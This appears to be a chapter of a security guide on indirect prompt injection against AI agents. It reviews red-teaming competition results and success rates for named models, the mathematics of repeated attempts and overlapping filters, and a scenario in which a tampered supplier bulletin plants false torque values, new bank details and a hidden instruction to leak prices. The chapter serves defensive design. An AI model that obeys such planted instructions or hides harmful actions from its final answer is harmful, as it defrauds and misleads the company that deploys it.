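There was still no settled way to measure agent security when CAISI (2026) asked the public for methods in January. Two months later, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan had run with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

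An attack usually counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no hint of it, so the published rates are lower than the rates of harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those stayed hidden. A buyer who reads only the agent's final answer would miss the hidden ones, so the manufacturer's test has to count harmful actions using the order system and the mail server.

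The attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on how it is measured. The 0.5% figure is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including those by beginners. Participants broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. In the Gray Swan tests mentioned earlier, which used stronger attacks, the single-attempt rate was about 5%. All three figures can be correct, so a supplier that quotes one should also state what it counted.

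In other respects the competition favored attackers, who saw the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not always more robust, so a customer can't judge a model's security from its general test scores.

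Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from July. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

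The success rate of attacks depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a browser, the rate before safeguards was about 31%. Anthropic reports no successful browser attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

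That is real progress, though the result comes from the model's own developer. The 129 scenarios aren't a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The manufacturer can therefore expect a well-chosen model to resist most hostile emails, but it shouldn't rely on that to keep payments safe.

### A hundred attempts and three filters

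A low success rate can still be a large risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. A dishonest supplier who sends one email each working day would make 100 attempts in about five months.

The manufacturer can also work backwards from a target. To keep the chance of any success over 100 attempts below 5%, it needs a success rate of about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 attempts with no successes. Few companies will run such a test, which is a good reason to limit the damage from a successful attempt instead.

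Real attempts are seldom independent. For Opus 5, a success rate of 0.2% per attempt would give 3.0% within 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Repeating an attack that a model consistently resists adds little to the chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, so the real figure could be above or below 63%.

Independence matters even more for layers of defence. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same attack with a probability of

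0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose 5% of attacks get past all three filters because they read like ordinary business letters. Out of 1,000 malicious documents, at least 50 then get through instead of one, however well the filters do on the rest. A fourth filter with the same weakness would also miss those 50.

Dziemian and colleagues found signs that models share weaknesses. They took the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where 44% to 81% worked, depending on the model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of 41 scenarios. The attacks targeted the agents' own models rather than filters, but a company that uses one language model to check another should expect some of the same overlap.

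The team should send the same attacks through all three filters and count how many pass every one, rather than estimate that number by multiplying the miss rates in the suppliers' brochures. If the count is far above that estimate, money for another filter would be better spent on a different kind of control, such as the token that limits an order to €600.

### One malicious bulletin in three systems

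Suppose somebody breaks into a supplier's portal and replaces a service bulletin. The new version gives a false torque value for a bearing cap and overstates the normal vibration level for the press. It also contains new bank account details and an invisible instruction to send out other suppliers' prices. The documentation team imports the bulletin for the assistant, and the supplier's office, unaware of the change, emails it to the purchasing agent with an invoice.

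| System | What the bulletin could cause | Control | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure model | An engineer copies the false vibration figure into the settings | CM-04, replay of past readings before a change | Stops it, because the model now misses known breakdowns |
| Assistant | The model follows the invisible instruction | SI-10, removal of invisible text at import | Stops it |
| Assistant | A technician uses the false torque value | SI-15, torque check | No effect, since the value is in the passage |
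| Assistant | The same | SR-04, record of which answers used the bulletin | Limits the damage once somebody notices |
| Agent | The model follows the instruction in the attachment | SI-10, filter | May detect it |
| Agent | It tries to read other suppliers' prices | AC-06, token for one task | Stops it |
| Agent | It tries to pay the new account | AC-04, policy on where values come from | Stops it |
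| Agent | It orders too many parts from this supplier | MFR-01, limits and approval | Limits the damage |

The failure model does not take the bulletin as input, but people can enter the false figure into its settings. The model may also help reveal the attack. If technicians tighten bearings to the wrong torque, the bearings may vibrate more and raise the model's scores, which could lead someone to ask why so many recently repaired presses need attention.

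The agent has the most power of the three systems, but controls outside its model stop the two worst outcomes. The most dangerous gap is in the assistant, even though it can only write text. The false torque value comes from an approved source, contains no instruction and passes the output check, so none of the controls in the matrix stops it.

The manufacturer should therefore add a row. The import program can compare each new bulletin with the previous edition and list every torque, pressure and voltage that has changed. The documentation manager then phones the supplier to confirm those values before the bulletin enters the index. This takes only a few calls a month, and the team can test the control by altering one value in a test bulletin.

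### When to redo the mapping

Most changes affect only some rows, so the manufacturer doesn't have to start again each time. The table lists the four main triggers.

| Trigger | Example | Rows to review first | Test to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New tool | The assistant can send email | AC-04, AC-06, output controls | Attempts to misuse the tool |
| New data source | A second supplier's portal | SR-04, SI-10, reading rights | False alarms on the new documents, and a planted false one |
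| New model version | The host retires the old model | CM-02, and every row tested with the old model | The full set of attacks and ordinary tasks |
| New supplier term | The host keeps prompts for 90 days instead of 30 | Owner, evidence and residual risk | A check of what the prompts contain |

A new model version causes the most work. Kressel and colleagues warn that it may not be immediately obvious how a revised model affects a system's behaviour, and they suggest continual testing. A better model can also break something that depended on the old one. For example, a new model that follows long documents more faithfully may follow a hidden instruction that the old one overlooked.

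New supplier terms are the easiest to miss, because nothing changes in the software and the notice may go to the legal department. SAFE-AI's controls for acquired models include SR-08, on notification agreements. The manufacturer can use it to require the supplier to notify the owner named in the matrix of changes to retention, location, subcontractors and model versions.

Kressel and colleagues also warn about "off-label use", in which someone takes a component from one setting and uses it in another. If a second factory started using the failure model for its pumps, the model, data and contract would stay the same, but the tests on presses would no longer apply. The manufacturer should treat a new use as a fifth trigger.

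To make the triggers work, the company can tie them to steps people already take. The release check on the list of tools can also cover the model version, and the purchasing department can refuse to sign changed terms until the control's owner has read them.

### The assistant gets permission to send email

Technicians often want answers on their phones, so a developer proposes a tool that lets the assistant email answers to them. In the simplest design, the model writes the message and fills in the recipient.

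This makes the assistant agentic and lets it send out the confidential documents it reads. Four of the five hidden tasks in CAISI's repeated-attempt test relied on sending email, which suggests that an attacker can do a lot with this one permission.

| Part of the mapping | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of system | Generative | Agentic |
| AC-04 | Empty | Text from a document may not choose a recipient, and a message may go only to people who may read its sources |
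| AC-06 | Reading rights of the technician | The same, plus a permission to send one message per request |
| Output control | SI-15, checks on the displayed answer | SI-15, plus a version of MFR-01 that checks recipient, attachments and number of messages |
| Owner | Documentation manager | The same, plus the mail administrator |
| Measures | Attack success and false refusals | The same, plus messages delivered and unauthorised messages |
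| Residual risk | A technician believes a false answer | The same, plus a leak within the permitted recipients |

For systems with this kind of power, Kressel and colleagues recommend that a human approve every action. An approver who had to review 200 messages a day would soon stop reading them. If the technicians approved their own messages, they would at least see the recipient, but many would probably approve them without checking.

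A different design removes most of the new risk. When the technician presses a button, the program sends the answer to the company address linked to the technician's login, as plain text without images or attachments. The model controls neither the recipient nor the timing. The assistant is therefore still generative by the test of who determines the next action, and the AC-04 cell can stay empty with a new reason, "the program sets the recipient".

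The team still has to test this reason. It can plant a document that tells the assistant to copy in an outside address, then press the button 100 times and check the mail server's log for any recipient other than the technician. If technicians later ask to forward answers to suppliers, emailing outside recipients brings back the risk of a leak, and the team has to fill the cell before releasing the change.
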